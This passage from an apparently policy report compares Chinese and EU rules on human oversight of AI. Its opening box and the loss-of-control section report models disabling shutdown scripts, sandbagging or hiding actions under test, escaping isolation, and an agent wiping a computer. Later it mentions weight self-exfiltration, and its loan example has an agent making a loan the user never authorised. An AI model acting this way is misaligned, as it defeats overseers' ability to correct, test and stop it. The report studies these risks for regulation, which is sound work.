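The framework also has a box on unintended autonomous behaviour, which cites industry reports of models that continued a task after being told to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Other models detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some used weaknesses in the test environment to escape isolation and break into real external systems to improve their scores. The framework concludes that such behaviour calls into question people's ability to control and interrupt AI and the validity of safety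 tests.

The box names no models or experiments, so readers can't tell how often this happened or how artificial the conditions were. Even so, a committee working under the CAC's guidance treats resistance to shutdown as a present technical risk and lists it alongside hallucination and malicious instructions.

### The industry pact of November 2026

Item 13 of the Agent Opinions encourages companies to write their own rules, and the pact is the first large result. Kuai Keji's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) describes it as a way to carry out that policy. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology drafted the pact with 19 other organisations, including Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei, Baidu and Xiaomi, and published it on 4 November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. A federation of internet associations organised the work.

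Its eight measures cover trust between agents, shared infrastructure, interoperability, security, governance, users' rights, industrial use and wider access to the technology. Some concern safety, while others are mainly about building a market. On security, the signatories promise to improve risk assessment, monitoring, control of behaviour and "circuit breakers" that stop an agent when something abnormal happens. They also promise to try to use reliable models and plug-ins, share information about risks and deal with incidents together, according to Science and Technology Daily's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026). The governance measure, which Yicai's *华为、阿里等20家单位：共同抵制利用智能体实施算法压榨、黑灰产等行为* (2026) quotes, commits them to building rules into agents and testing whether agents follow them.

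The signatories have agreed to supervision by industry bodies and the public. Reports of the pact mention no deadline, outside audit or penalty. A company could install a circuit breaker that reacts only after thousands of failures and still claim to have kept its promise. The pact would be more useful if the companies published how often their circuit breakers stopped an agent, how often they should have done so and what went wrong.

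Sharing information could matter more than the individual promises. If one company discovers a plug-in that steals passwords and tells the other 19, they can block it the same day. But companies will hesitate to report failures that embarrass them in front of competitors, and the regulator might use a report against the company that filed it.

Tracing an agent's actions also requires an agreed way to identify the agent. Yicai's *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (2026) describes the first national standards on connecting agents, GB/Z 185-2026, which provide for identity codes, accounts and credentials. The GB/Z prefix marks them as technical guidance. At the computing conference, Yu Rui, a researcher at a Ministry of Public Security institute, argued that agents need a digital identity system because they cannot bear legal responsibility and the people, organisations or platforms behind them must.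 An identity code helps find these parties, but investigators will also need the logs to show a court whether the agent's error came from the model, a plug-in or the user's vague instruction.

Ao Li, a vice-president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told Science and Technology Daily that connections between agents from different companies and platforms were still undergoing technical validation. In the same article, the engineer Wu Hequan warned that agents learn, change and call on other agents, unlike traditional apps, whose functions are fairly fixed. He recommended checks before an agent acts, audits of its behaviour while it runs and tracing afterwards.

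### Two Chinese views of loss of control

Many Chinese experts think people exaggerate the danger of agents escaping control. Geopolitechs summarises their argument in its commentary on the Agent Opinions. They argue that stories about an agent acquiring ever more money and computing power assume it has unlimited resources and permissions, whereas in practice people can limit its computing quota, credit and access, and shut it down.

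This argument is strong when someone else enforces the limit. If the woman's bank refuses all payments above 5,000 yuan, the travel agent can't spend more by reasoning cleverly or ignoring its instructions. It would have to break into the bank or deceive someone there. Many businesses already use such limits for employees and don't need to understand an employee's mind to make them work.

A speaker at the computing conference turned the same idea into four prohibitions. An AI system may plan, improve itself, and use resources and tools, but it may not set its own ultimate goals, approve its own evolution, or expand its resources or permissions. These aims are clear, but each needs a mechanism to enforce it. Xiao Yajun, who works on security at Huawei, told the conference that keeping agents within set boundaries was the greatest current challenge, because together they could form a system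 of unprecedented complexity.

More seriously, the preface to Framework 3.0 warns of signs that AI is accelerating its own development through autonomous learning and recursive self-improvement, in which a system helps to make itself more capable. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this change will exceed people's ability to foresee and control it. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already found growing concern about loss of control in version 2.0.

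Someone could hold both views, because a limit may work for today's travel agent and fail for a much more capable system. But the reports in the framework's box weaken the confident view in one respect, since a quota or an off switch restrains an agent only if the agent cannot change it. The bank's limit meets this condition, but a shutdown script on a computer where the agent can edit files does not. One conference speaker described a student's agent that was supposed to work in an isolated environment but wiped the student's computer.

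Limits on individual agents can also fail to contain a fault that many agents share. If 10,000 AI travel agents use the same model and each may spend 5,000 yuan, a shared fault could put 50 million yuan at risk without any agent exceeding its budget. Besides the limit on each account, a regulator would need a limit on the whole service or a way to stop all the agents at once.

Choosing the right limits is harder. Companies will base a new model's access partly on its test results. If the model can recognise a test and hide its abilities, as the framework reports some have done, companies may give it permissions they would otherwise have refused.

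## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Under China's ethics measures, a company's own committee considers whether users can control a system and intervene in it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes that ability a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires the company that makes such a system to design it so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the organisation that uses it to appoint people who are fit to do so. In July 2026 the EU postponed both duties, to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

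### Which systems count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first, which European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) calls the product safety route, covers AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent safety assessment. AI used in robot-assisted surgery is an example. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting CVs, managing workers, credit scoring and identifying people remotely by their faces.

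The Chinese delivery platform's software for suspending riders would be high-risk in the EU because it manages workers. A private tool that reads medical scans would probably be high-risk too, though it may fall outside China's public-opinion trigger. A general chatbot that invents a criminal record for someone's neighbour usually would not be high-risk.

An Annex III system is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts documents into a standard format. The provider makes this judgement itself, but must document it before launch and register the system. National authorities can request the assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption, so a provider of CV-ranking software can't avoid the rules by claiming that the software does only preparatory work.

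The Commission published draft guidelines on these distinctions on 19 May 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they would extend the high-risk category to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The target for the final text is the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The final guidelines will not be binding either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

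### Provider and deployer

In EU law, a software firm that sells a program for ranking job applicants is the provider, and a logistics company that buys it to help choose warehouse managers is the deployer.

The provider has the longer list of duties. It must manage risks, document the system, test its accuracy and put it through a conformity assessment before sale, then add the CE marking that shows compliance. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this assessment itself. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, outside assessment bodies currently have a role under Annex III only for biometric systems. The software firm would thus judge its own arrangements for human oversight, much as a Chinese company writes the self-assessment for its algorithm filing. Officials can check the firm's work later, and a breach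 can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The logistics company becomes the provider if it sells the program under its own name or substantially modifies it. The original firm must then hand over technical documents, disclose known failures and give the new provider access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. A company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and technical access the provider will get, although a small firm may have little power over the terms. By contrast, the Chinese rules leave a small chatbot firm and its model supplier to divide such tasks themselves.

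### Article 14 clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, and the postponement did not change the wording. Paragraph 1 requires the system to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A recruiter could check every ranking, a sample of them, or only the ones the software flags as doubtful, because the paragraph does not require a person to approve every output.

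Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The paragraph gives particular weight to risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so the overseer has the demanding job of catching errors that the engineers could not remove.

Under paragraph 3, the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the product where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The software firm might build a screen that hides the score until the recruiter has read the CV, or tell the logistics company to have a second recruiter look at every rejected applicant.

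Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do.

| Clause | Ability | What it could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that it learned mainly from office jobs, and notices odd scores for warehouse staff |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | She forms her own view before she looks at the score |
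| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "80" is a probability, a percentile or a count of matching keywords |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She interviews someone whom the program ranked last |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She stops a batch before the rejection emails go out |

These abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider has some room to argue that its product needs less.

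Clause (b) is the weakest of the five because it concerns only awareness of automation bias. A recruiter may know about the bias and still accept bad scores at the end of a long day. On a literal reading, an on-screen warning could satisfy the clause, since the provider does not have to show that users reject wrong outputs. The provider also has little influence over the conditions in which the bias develops, such as the deployer's deadlines and staffing.

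Clause (d) is stronger because the overseer must be able to depart from the output "in any particular situation". This rules out a product that sends rejections automatically with no way to reverse them. But an employer could still discourage overrides by requiring a written reason for each one and none for agreement.

Unlike a ranking program, which is easy and mostly harmless to stop, a machine that is delivering insulin might be dangerous to stop. Its designer would have to work out a safe state, perhaps a low fixed dose and an alarm that calls a nurse.

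### Two people for a face match

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares passing faces with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

A second reviewer helps more if the two reviewers work "separately". Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, 1,000 false matches lead to about ten wrong identifications. If the second reviewer sees the first reviewer's answers and goes along with 60% of the first reviewer's mistakes, there are about 60. Even reviewers who work apart may make the same mistake, because they are looking at the same blurred photograph.

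The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these settings could lead to an arrest or a deportation. The European Commission's *Article 26* provides a partial substitute when police search recorded images. Officers need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification of a suspect based on objective facts. They may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the match alone.

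### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires the logistics company to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Because overseers must have authority, an employer would be in breach if its recruiter could not overrule the program. The person named in a Chinese algorithm filing need not have any power over the system.

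The article sets no minimum for training hours, staff numbers or time per decision. A fully trained recruiter who has to review 400 applications in four hours has 36 seconds for each. Her employer could argue that she has authority and competence, so the dispute would probably be about whether she has "necessary support".

The company must also monitor the program. If it has reason to think that using the program as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. Suspension therefore depends on somebody noticing the problem. After a serious incident, the company must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

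Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If the software runs on the provider's servers, the provider keeps the logs it controls. The logs may show which applicants the program rejected, but Article 26 does not require the recruiter to record why she agreed with a rejection. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work, and must tell applicants when using one to assess them.

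Some deployers, including public bodies, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using an AI system, and describe their oversight measures in that assessment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template for the assessment until 15 January 2027.

### What applies in December 2026

Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before Articles 14 and 26 would have begun to apply.

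| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and enforcement of those that apply |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
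| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

Many systems will be exempt for longer. The high-risk duties cover a system already on the market when they take effect only if its design later changes significantly. A single earlier sale is enough, so if the software firm sells a first copy in November 2027, it can go on selling the same model without meeting Article 14. Providers therefore have a reason to launch early, although few software companies will want to leave a product unchanged for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

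The Omnibus also weakened companies' duty, which has applied since 2025, to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. Companies now only have to take measures that support such knowledge. The training requirement for overseers in Article 26 did not change.

The official reason for the delay was that companies lacked technical standards and many countries had not set up their authorities. A high-risk system that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the matching part of the Act, so a standard on oversight would specify fairly precisely what the software firm should build. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

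The oversight standard is still a draft and may change. The table of contents in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, is more concrete than Article 14. It has headings on how quickly a person must react, on overload, and on cases where real-time intervention is technically impossible. It distinguishes between continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and later review. It also covers testing for automation bias and the independence of people who check face matches. According to DIN, the public could comment until 7 October 2026.

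On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission still has to complete guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on deployers' duties, and must pay particular attention to small companies in doing so.

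Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only give the EU more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks it demands too little could make the same criticism of the delay, since Article 14 does not protect an applicant rejected by a program in 2026.

### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

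Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Chinese law has a comparable right to refuse, but it does not specify who must then decide.

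The obvious way to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR is to have someone approve automated decisions without reviewing them. Guidance issued by EU data protection authorities in 2018 therefore requires meaningful involvement by a person with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's protection, because the agency would deny having decided anything and the lender could not explain how the score was calculated.

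The same reasoning could apply to recruitment. If the logistics company interviews nearly everyone who scores above 70 and nobody below, the ranking may already be the decision, whatever the recruiter does afterwards. The Court did not set a percentage, so a company whose recruiters depart from the ranking in one case in 20 cannot be sure whether the ranking counts as the decision. Its override rate would be useful evidence for or against that conclusion.

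In February 2025 the Court added a right to an explanation that the affected person can understand. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to learn which of her data the system had used and how, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

Article 22 of the GDPR protects a person against a particular decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act regulates a product before anyone uses it. Article 22 also doesn't apply to systems that make no decisions about individuals, such as a controller in a power station.

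### General-purpose models and loss of control

Article 14 does not apply to large language models themselves. The AI Act has separate duties for them, which have applied since August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

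A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. It lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code connects loss of control with deception, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and models that improve other models. Signatories must try to prevent a model from deceiving its testers, for example by hiding what it can do. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. If a model copies its own weights to an outside computer, the provider has five days to send a first report.

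The recruiter judges single outputs, while a model developer has to show before release that people will still be able to stop the model later. The Code also requires the developer to decide who inside the company is responsible for risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, describes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. The people in these roles must receive enough staff, money, information and computing power. In the Code, however, "oversight" means supervising the company's risk management, and the person who does it may never look at an output.

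Signing the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026, and in November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Uuk reports that the Commission also wants to know about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, three civil society groups and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on what the companies declare about themselves. The Chinese filings share this weakness. The signatories want the EU to be able to check such claims, including those about test results and computing power use.

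### Compensation after harm

The revised Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim damages, which Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, so the maker of an AI system is strictly liable for its defects, whether or not anyone was overseeing the system.

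The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once Article 14 applies to medical devices, a patient injured by a device that nobody could stop would have a strong argument that it was defective.

The rejected applicant gains nothing from this, because the Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of private data, but not a lost job or discrimination by itself. The AI Liability Directive proposed in 2022 might have helped her. In claims based on fault, it would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February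 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. She can still rely on national discrimination law, under which the employer must disprove discrimination once she has shown facts that suggest it, but she may need access to the program's records to find those facts.

### Can people oversee AI effectively?

Article 14 assumes that a trained person with the right tools will catch errors that matter. Experiments give mixed and often discouraging results.

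The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested human oversight in settings close to those listed in Annex III. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system programmed either to be fair or to discriminate. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, though their own prejudices still had an effect. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI.

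Discrimination is hard to see one case at a time, which helps explain the result. If a program recommends 50% of men and 40% of equally qualified women, a recruiter who reviews 50 of each will on average see 25 men and 20 women recommended, a gap about the size of ordinary random variation. Among 1,000 of each, the gap would be about 100, which chance could not plausibly explain. An analyst with six months of logs could find a bias that even a careful recruiter would miss, but Article 26 only requires the company to keep the logs, not to analyze them.

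Expertise helps people catch an AI's errors, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The radiologists could see the whole image and were free to disagree with any suggestion. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

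Training in AI may not solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave ChatGPT's advice on six written cases to 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. They scored 73% on diagnosis, against 85% for the others. The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than believing bad advice. It was also small, and doctors may be more careful with real patients.

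The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to underperform the AI when the AI was better. This is a problem for Article 14's human oversight requirement, because companies will mostly buy systems that outperform their staff.

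An overseer can make results worse. For example, a program might make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and get 5% wrong. If a reviewer corrects 40% of the 50 errors but also overturns 4% of the 950 correct decisions, she removes 20 errors and adds 38, so the total rises from 50 to 68. If *e* is the program's error rate, *c* the share of errors she corrects and *f* the share of correct decisions she overturns, she reduces the total number of errors only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*. In this example, *f* would have to be below about 2.1%, and the limit gets stricter as the program improves. She may still be worth having if the errors she corrects are much more serious than the ones she adds.

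### Ben Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks rules on human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He also argued that the policies still make flawed tools look safe, so governments adopt algorithms they could not otherwise justify. When something goes wrong, the blame can then fall on the front-line employee who approved the output rather than on the officials and vendors who chose the tool.

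Green would require a government agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

One reply is that, besides requiring human oversight, the AI Act bans some uses outright and also makes high-risk systems meet requirements on data, accuracy and risk management. This answers part of the objection, but most Annex III providers will certify their own compliance, and a provider under commercial pressure may be tempted to count on the deployer's staff to catch problems its engineers did not fix.

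Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts much of the evidence but draws a different conclusion. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he proposes treating overseers as fallible officials, as democracies treat other people with power. They would have to give reasons, serve limited terms, make some decisions together and answer to someone who checks their work. For a private employer, this is more practical than Green's plan, because an employer has no electorate to consult. But it costs money, and a company could easily choose overseers who want the project to succeed.

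Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that, besides correcting errors, a person may slow a process down, give reasons, treat the applicant with dignity or take responsibility. A recruiter who catches few mistakes might still give applicants a chance to explain gaps in their CVs. That is a good reason to keep her, but it does not justify telling the public that she makes the program safe.

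Evidence about a particular system would be more conclusive than the general argument. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts simple checklists, which may miss whether oversight works, with experiments, which cost more and depend on the setting. Airports already run such experiments by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff check. The software firm could likewise insert wrong rankings and count how many the recruiters catch. Article 14 does not expressly require such tests, so whether providers must run them may depend on the final standard's provisions on testing for automation bias.

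## One loan agent under Chinese and EU rules

Chinese filing duties and EU oversight duties seldom apply to the same product, so the texts alone do not show which system is stricter. Suppose a bank offers the same AI agent to the public in China and the EU. The agent answers questions about borrowing, assesses people who apply for small loans and pays the money to those it approves, usually within minutes and without an employee taking part. It combines a language model rented from another company, which handles the conversation, with the bank's own credit model, which predicts whether an applicant will repay.

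Such a product would be close to current practice. Jiang (2026), in *Lenders bank on smart tech for upgrade*, reports that Chinese banks already use AI in decision-making and risk control. Automated lending is older. Draft Chinese rules from May 2020, quoted by Han Kun, defined an "internet loan" as one where the bank takes the application and assesses the risk automatically online, and also completes the approval, contract and payout online. The agent would add a conversation to this process.

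The applicant is a nurse who wants 40,000 yuan (about US$5,700), or €5,000 in the EU version, to repair her roof.

Under Chinese rules, the bank is the provider because it offers the service to the public. Under EU law, it is both provider and deployer. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) notes that a company can have both roles if it makes and uses its own AI. The bank is therefore responsible for both designing human oversight and staffing it.

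### Before launch

In China, the bank must first decide whether the public-opinion trigger covers a loan agent. The agent is unlikely to mobilise the public, but the "information sharing" category is so broad that a cautious bank would submit an algorithm filing naming a responsible employee and assess the service's security itself. If the rented language model is already on file, the bank could probably register the application with the local CAC office and avoid the full large-model filing. If the bank offered its own language model, officials might test it over several rounds.

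Those tests cover what the agent says, including whether its answers are discriminatory. They would not reveal that the credit model refuses nurses from one province more often than equally reliable nurses from another. The self-assessment for decision algorithms is more relevant to this kind of bias, but the bank writes it. Under the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), the bank must also assess how automated decisions affect individuals and keep the report in its own files.

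The National Financial Regulatory Administration supervises the lending. On 18 June 2026 it issued its first dedicated AI framework for banks and insurers, a set of 32 guiding principles. The Asian Banker's *Can China's banks turn AI governance from a board mandate* describes the framework as making AI a matter for the board. The framework is guidance, but a bank would be unwise to ignore guidance from its own supervisor. The Agent Opinions also envisage filing and testing requirements for agents in sensitive sectors, which probably include finance, but do not themselves impose them.

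In the EU, the credit model makes the agent high-risk. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses whose postponed duties apply from 2 December 2027. From then on, the bank will have to check for itself that the agent complies with the AI Act, register it in an EU database and assess its effect on fundamental rights. The national financial supervisor will be able to inspect the documents, but nobody outside the bank has to approve them before launch.

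A bank that launched the agent in December 2026 would still need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. Ordinary banking supervision would also apply, but no AI authority would have to review the agent before it started lending. The exemption for systems already on the market could also cover the agent until the bank significantly changed its design. How much retraining of the credit model would count as such a change is debatable.

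### In daily use

The EU version must already tell the nurse that she is dealing with AI. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the postponement mostly did not affect the Act's transparency duties, which generally apply from 2 August 2026. From December 2027 the bank must also give a credit officer the training and authority to oversee, override and stop the agent.

A refusal can wait until the officer has reviewed it, but a payout is harder to oversee because the nurse may have paid the roofer before the officer opens the file. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14(4) of the AI Act assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents in practice. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that reactive oversight reaches structural limits with agents, and proposes that people plan their oversight in advance. It suggests that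 Article 26 could require the deployer to draw up this plan. The bank might, for example, hold every payout above €3,000 for an hour, or let the agent approve loans but send every refusal to the officer.

China has had some advance limits of this kind since 2020, although regulators wrote them for ordinary lending software. The May 2020 draft required banks to have people verify results to supplement the risk model. Yu, Wang and Zhang, three finance lawyers, say the requirement addresses the danger of hidden software defects, and cite a "fat-finger" trading error that disrupted the Chinese stock market in August 2013. The final Measures, published in July 2020, probably kept the requirement, since a review of the main changes by the lending-software firm Aifurui, *《商业银行互联网贷款管理暂行办法》正式发布，影响几何？* (2020), does not mention it.

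Aifurui's review quotes several other limits that would restrain the agent even if nobody was watching it:

- An unsecured consumer credit line may not exceed 200,000 yuan per person, unless the regulator adjusts the cap.
- If more than a month passes between approval and the first payout, the bank must reassess the borrower's credit.
- Where borrowers control the payments themselves, the bank must set a daily limit based on their past behaviour, transactions and credit.
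- The bank must monitor how well its risk model works, including actual defaults on the loans it approved, and have faults retested and corrected.

If a faulty update made the agent approve every applicant overnight, the cap and the daily limits would restrict the loss on each borrower but not the number of borrowers.

Monitoring defaults also fails to detect applicants who were wrongly refused. Suppose 10,000 people apply and the credit model refuses 3,000, of whom 600 would have repaid. The bank can count defaults among the 7,000 it approved and see whether the model is too generous, but it has no repayment records for the 600 because they never received loans. To find them, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of rejected applicants, which neither the Chinese nor the EU rules expressly require. The Chinese lending rules therefore protect the bank's money much better than they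 protect applicants who would repay.

Once the EU duties apply, the bank will have to act if it has reason to think that the agent endangers fundamental rights, which gives it more reason to examine refusals. It can already check for some forms of bias, for example by comparing refusal rates by ethnic origin. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals to the 2026 amendments that deployers may exceptionally process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This provision allows the bank to run such checks but does not require them.

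### When the nurse objects

Suppose the agent refuses the nurse a loan. Under Article 24 of China's PIPL, she can ask for an explanation and reject a decision made by software alone, but the article does not specify who must reconsider her application.

The lending rules may help the nurse less than they help a successful applicant. The 2020 draft required banks to store their loan agreements and data on the key steps in lending, and to let borrowers consult them at any time. But according to Yu and colleagues, this applied only where there was a lending relationship. She has none, because the agent turned her down. She could sue and cite the Beijing Internet Court's case about the deleted post, in which the platform had to explain the standard its reviewers had applied, but another court would not have to follow that ruling.

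In the EU, the SCHUFA ruling arose from a refused loan much like hers. Her case is simpler because the bank both calculates the score and makes the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR entitles her to human intervention even if the bank can rely on the contract exception. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, adds a right to ask the lender to review an automated credit assessment.

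Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. The loan applicant probably could not use it yet. Steptoe reports that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Section 1 contains the rules that define a high-risk system. Article 86 is in another chapter, so its date did not change, but it is hard to apply without those definitions.

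None of these rights entitles her to the loan. A reviewer who examines her application properly may still conclude that she cannot afford the repayments.

### After a wrongful refusal or an unauthorised loan

Suppose the refusal was wrong because the agent mixed up her credit record with someone else's. She borrowed 40,000 yuan from another lender for a year at 18% interest, when the bank would have charged 8%. If she repays everything at the end of the year, the mistake costs her 4,000 yuan.

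The two systems are closer on compensation and fines than in their AI rules. The PIPL makes the Chinese bank prove that it was not at fault. The GDPR also lets the nurse claim compensation for a breach of its rules, and the bank avoids liability only by proving that it was not responsible for the harm. The caps on fines are similar, at 5% of turnover under the PIPL and 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, under the GDPR. The EU's revised product liability rules would not help the nurse, since they do not cover purely financial loss.

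The problems are different if the agent makes a loan the nurse never authorised. She asks what 40,000 yuan would cost her, and the agent treats the question as acceptance and pays the money into her account. Because she never agreed to borrow, under ordinary contract law in both China and the EU she should have to return the money but not pay the interest set in the loan terms. The Hangzhou ruling on a chatbot's unauthorised promise would be of little use to the bank, because the bank deliberately gave its agent the power to lend and it was the nurse who did not consent.

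The 2020 draft would have made this error less likely. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the draft required applicants to spend a minimum amount of time reading the contract. This requirement slows down hurried borrowers, and it would also keep an agent from signing for a loan when the user had only asked about one. A sensible reading of the non-binding Agent Opinions is that only the user may decide to take on a debt.

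The Chinese financial regulator could summon the bank's directors or senior managers, and the CAC could start by calling the employee named in the algorithm filing. The bank could not easily blame the language model's supplier, because a February 2021 notice from the banking regulator (republished by DigiChina in a translation from the China Copyright and Media blog) tells banks to assess lending risk themselves and not to outsource crucial steps. In the EU, too, the nurse would deal with the bank, which could then try to recover its losses from the supplier under their contract.

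### The results side by side

In the table, † marks a duty or right that depends on the high-risk rules and so has practical effect only from 2 December 2027. ‡ marks guidance or a recommended standard, which is not binding in itself.

| Moment | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch: who files | Bank files the algorithm with the CAC (Algorithm Provisions, Art. 24; Generative AI Measures, Art. 17) and registers the application (CAC practice) | Bank registers the agent in an EU database (AI Act, Art. 49)† |
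| Before launch: who assesses | Bank assesses security (Generative AI Measures, Art. 17) and effects on individuals (PIPL, Art. 55) | Bank assesses data protection (GDPR, Art. 35), conformity and fundamental rights (AI Act, Arts. 43 and 27)† |
| Before launch: who sees the result | CAC receives the filing; the public sees a short entry (Algorithm Provisions, Arts. 24–26) | Financial supervisor can inspect the documents (AI Act, Art. 74)† |
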